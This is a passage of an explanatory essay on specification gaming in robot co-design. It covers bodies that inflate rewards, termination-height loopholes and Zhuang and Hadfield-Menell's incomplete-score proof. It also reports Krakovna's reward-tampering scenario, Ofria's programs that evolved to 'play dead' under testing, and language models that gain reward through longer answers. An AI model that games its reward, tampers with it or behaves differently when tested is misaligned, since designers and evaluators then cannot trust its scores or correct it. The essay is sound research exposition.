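Müller and Hoffmann describe how a housefly estimates its distance from objects by how fast they move across its eye, which also depends on the sine of their angle from its direction of flight. The light-sensitive cells are closer together at the front of the eye, and this spacing cancels out the effect of the angle, so the same simple motion-detecting circuit works across the whole eye. With evenly spaced cells, the fly's brain would have to make the correction. In co-design, a body change that alters sensor readings could help a robot, but it could also inflate a score that uses those readings. For instance, longer legs could increase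 a reward for keeping a distance sensor clear just by lifting the sensor above the obstacles.

Changing a robot's body can also change the effect of the rule that ends an episode. Qiu and colleagues calculate that the lower height limit for the standard Ant in Gymnasium is about 27% of its starting height, compared with between 56% and 71% for three other standard robots. These limits are fixed heights, so if an optimizer doubled the Ant's starting height, the 27% would fall to about 13%, and the robot could sink much further before the episode ended.

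Krakovna and colleagues warn about a more extreme problem that they call reward tampering, which violates designers' common assumption that an agent cannot affect its own task specification. In the real world, a very advanced system might take over the computer that stores its reward and set the reward to a high value. An Ant that grows taller leaves the reward and the height limit exactly as the programmer wrote them, but it weakens the assumption that an agent cannot influence how the rules apply to it.

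A reward written for one body can also undervalue good bodies. Fang and colleagues argue that a single fixed reward limits robots to a narrow range of movements, and that a long-legged robot might do better if its reward encouraged jumping.

### Qualities that the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an optimizer that tries to increase a score based on only some of the qualities the designer values. The designer always prefers more of each quality, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. Each quality also has a lowest possible level.

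If the optimization settles on a final state, every quality missing from the score provably ends up at its lowest possible level. For example, suppose the score counts only agility, and a leg has more than the minimum strength. Making the leg slightly weaker would free resources that could make it more agile and raise the score, so the search cannot have settled on that leg.

This does not have to be bad for the designer. Take a leg with agility $a$ and strength $s$, which the designer values equally, so that its total value is $a + s$. Let the resource limit be $a^2 + s^2 \leq 100$, the same kind of limit that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use in an example about content recommendation. The original leg has $a = 6$ and $s = 8$, for a value of 14. A search that maximizes agility alone then gives these results:

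| Lowest strength allowed | Final agility | Final strength | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.1 | 7 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 6 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 4 | 13.2 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Strength always falls to the minimum allowed. The new leg is slightly better than the original when that minimum is 7 and much worse when it is 0. For a real robot, the last row overstates the leg's value, since a leg with no strength is worthless however agile it is.

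Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete score must eventually do serious harm. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world has to be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected quality must be able to fall far enough. The value to the designer can then end up below any given level, whichever incomplete score the designer chose.

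Ha's walkers support part of this argument. His reward did not account for strength, and on nearly flat ground all four leg widths shrank to the minimum. The leg lengths did not all reach a limit, but length was not left out of the reward in the same way, because it directly affects how well the robot walks.

On the obstacle course, however, one lower leg became thicker, which would also have made it stronger, though strength earned no reward. The proof assumes that strength always uses up resources that could have improved the score. If Ha is right that the thick leg steadied the robot, the same material improved both the leg's strength and the robot's score, so the assumption did not hold.

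A body part at its size limit is not enough to show that the score left something out. Lehman and colleagues describe a swimming creature from Krčah's experiments with a tiny fin on its back. The fin was originally a large block that appeared by chance and later got in the way, which reduced the score. Krčah's program could not delete parts, so evolution shrank the block to the smallest size allowed and moved it to where it did the least harm. Nobody had a reason to want the block larger, so its small size does not point to anything missing from the score.

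A limit can also come from the robot's construction. *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) lets the segments of a four-legged robot's legs range from 70% to 130% of a reference size, because a joint in the thigh would get in the way of the motor's output axis if the segments were smaller, and the front and back legs would collide if they were larger. A leg at one of these limits is as small or as large as that robot's hardware allows, whereas Ha chose his 75% limit himself.

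The model does not cover the few-cube robots, because it assumes that the optimizer can reach only states that are really possible, and the faulty simulator allowed impossible movements. The model fits the tower only partly. The tower's designer presumably wanted a reasonably compact robot, and the reward left out compactness. But once the tower was tall enough to land beyond the finish, more height brought no more reward, so the reward did not favor an even less compact body.

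Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to prevent the harm. One is to hold the neglected qualities constant, which Ha's limit did loosely by keeping the legs close to their original size. The other is to keep revising the score, which they prove can bring steady improvement if the optimizer wastes nothing and makes only small changes between revisions. Krčah also revised his score, but his next search could move far from the earlier designs, and it found a larger exploit.

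### Gaming without a plan

None of these searches required information about how the score was calculated. Ha's method, for example, used only the total reward from each episode. A body parameter such as leg length cannot represent the scoring rule or an intention to deceive the person who wrote it.

Selection can also produce behaviour that looks like deception. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed those that were faster than their parents. The programs evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop copying, as if playing dead. When Ofria made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, the programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, which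 let some of them slip through the test. Selection is enough to explain this, because the test removed programs that copied faster during it and kept those that happened not to.

Krakovna and colleagues expect correct specifications to become more important as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. The towers show that a weak search can instead find the exploit and miss the intended behavior, because falling is easier to find than walking. A better search might have found a good walker, which outscores a tower that lands short of the finish. But a tower that reaches the finish scores about as well as the walker, so a better search would not reliably avoid it.

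Language models can earn a higher score simply by giving longer answers, much as a robot can by having a longer leg. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports this effect in models trained on human feedback. Models trained to solve mathematics problems often add correct but unnecessary steps, or use very few steps, without getting more answers right.

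The comparison with language models is limited because a model can read a description of how its answer will be judged and use that information, while a robot's body cannot. The evolved and trained bodies are therefore good evidence that a flawed score can produce gaming without any planning, but not about whether a system that can plan would deceive its evaluators.
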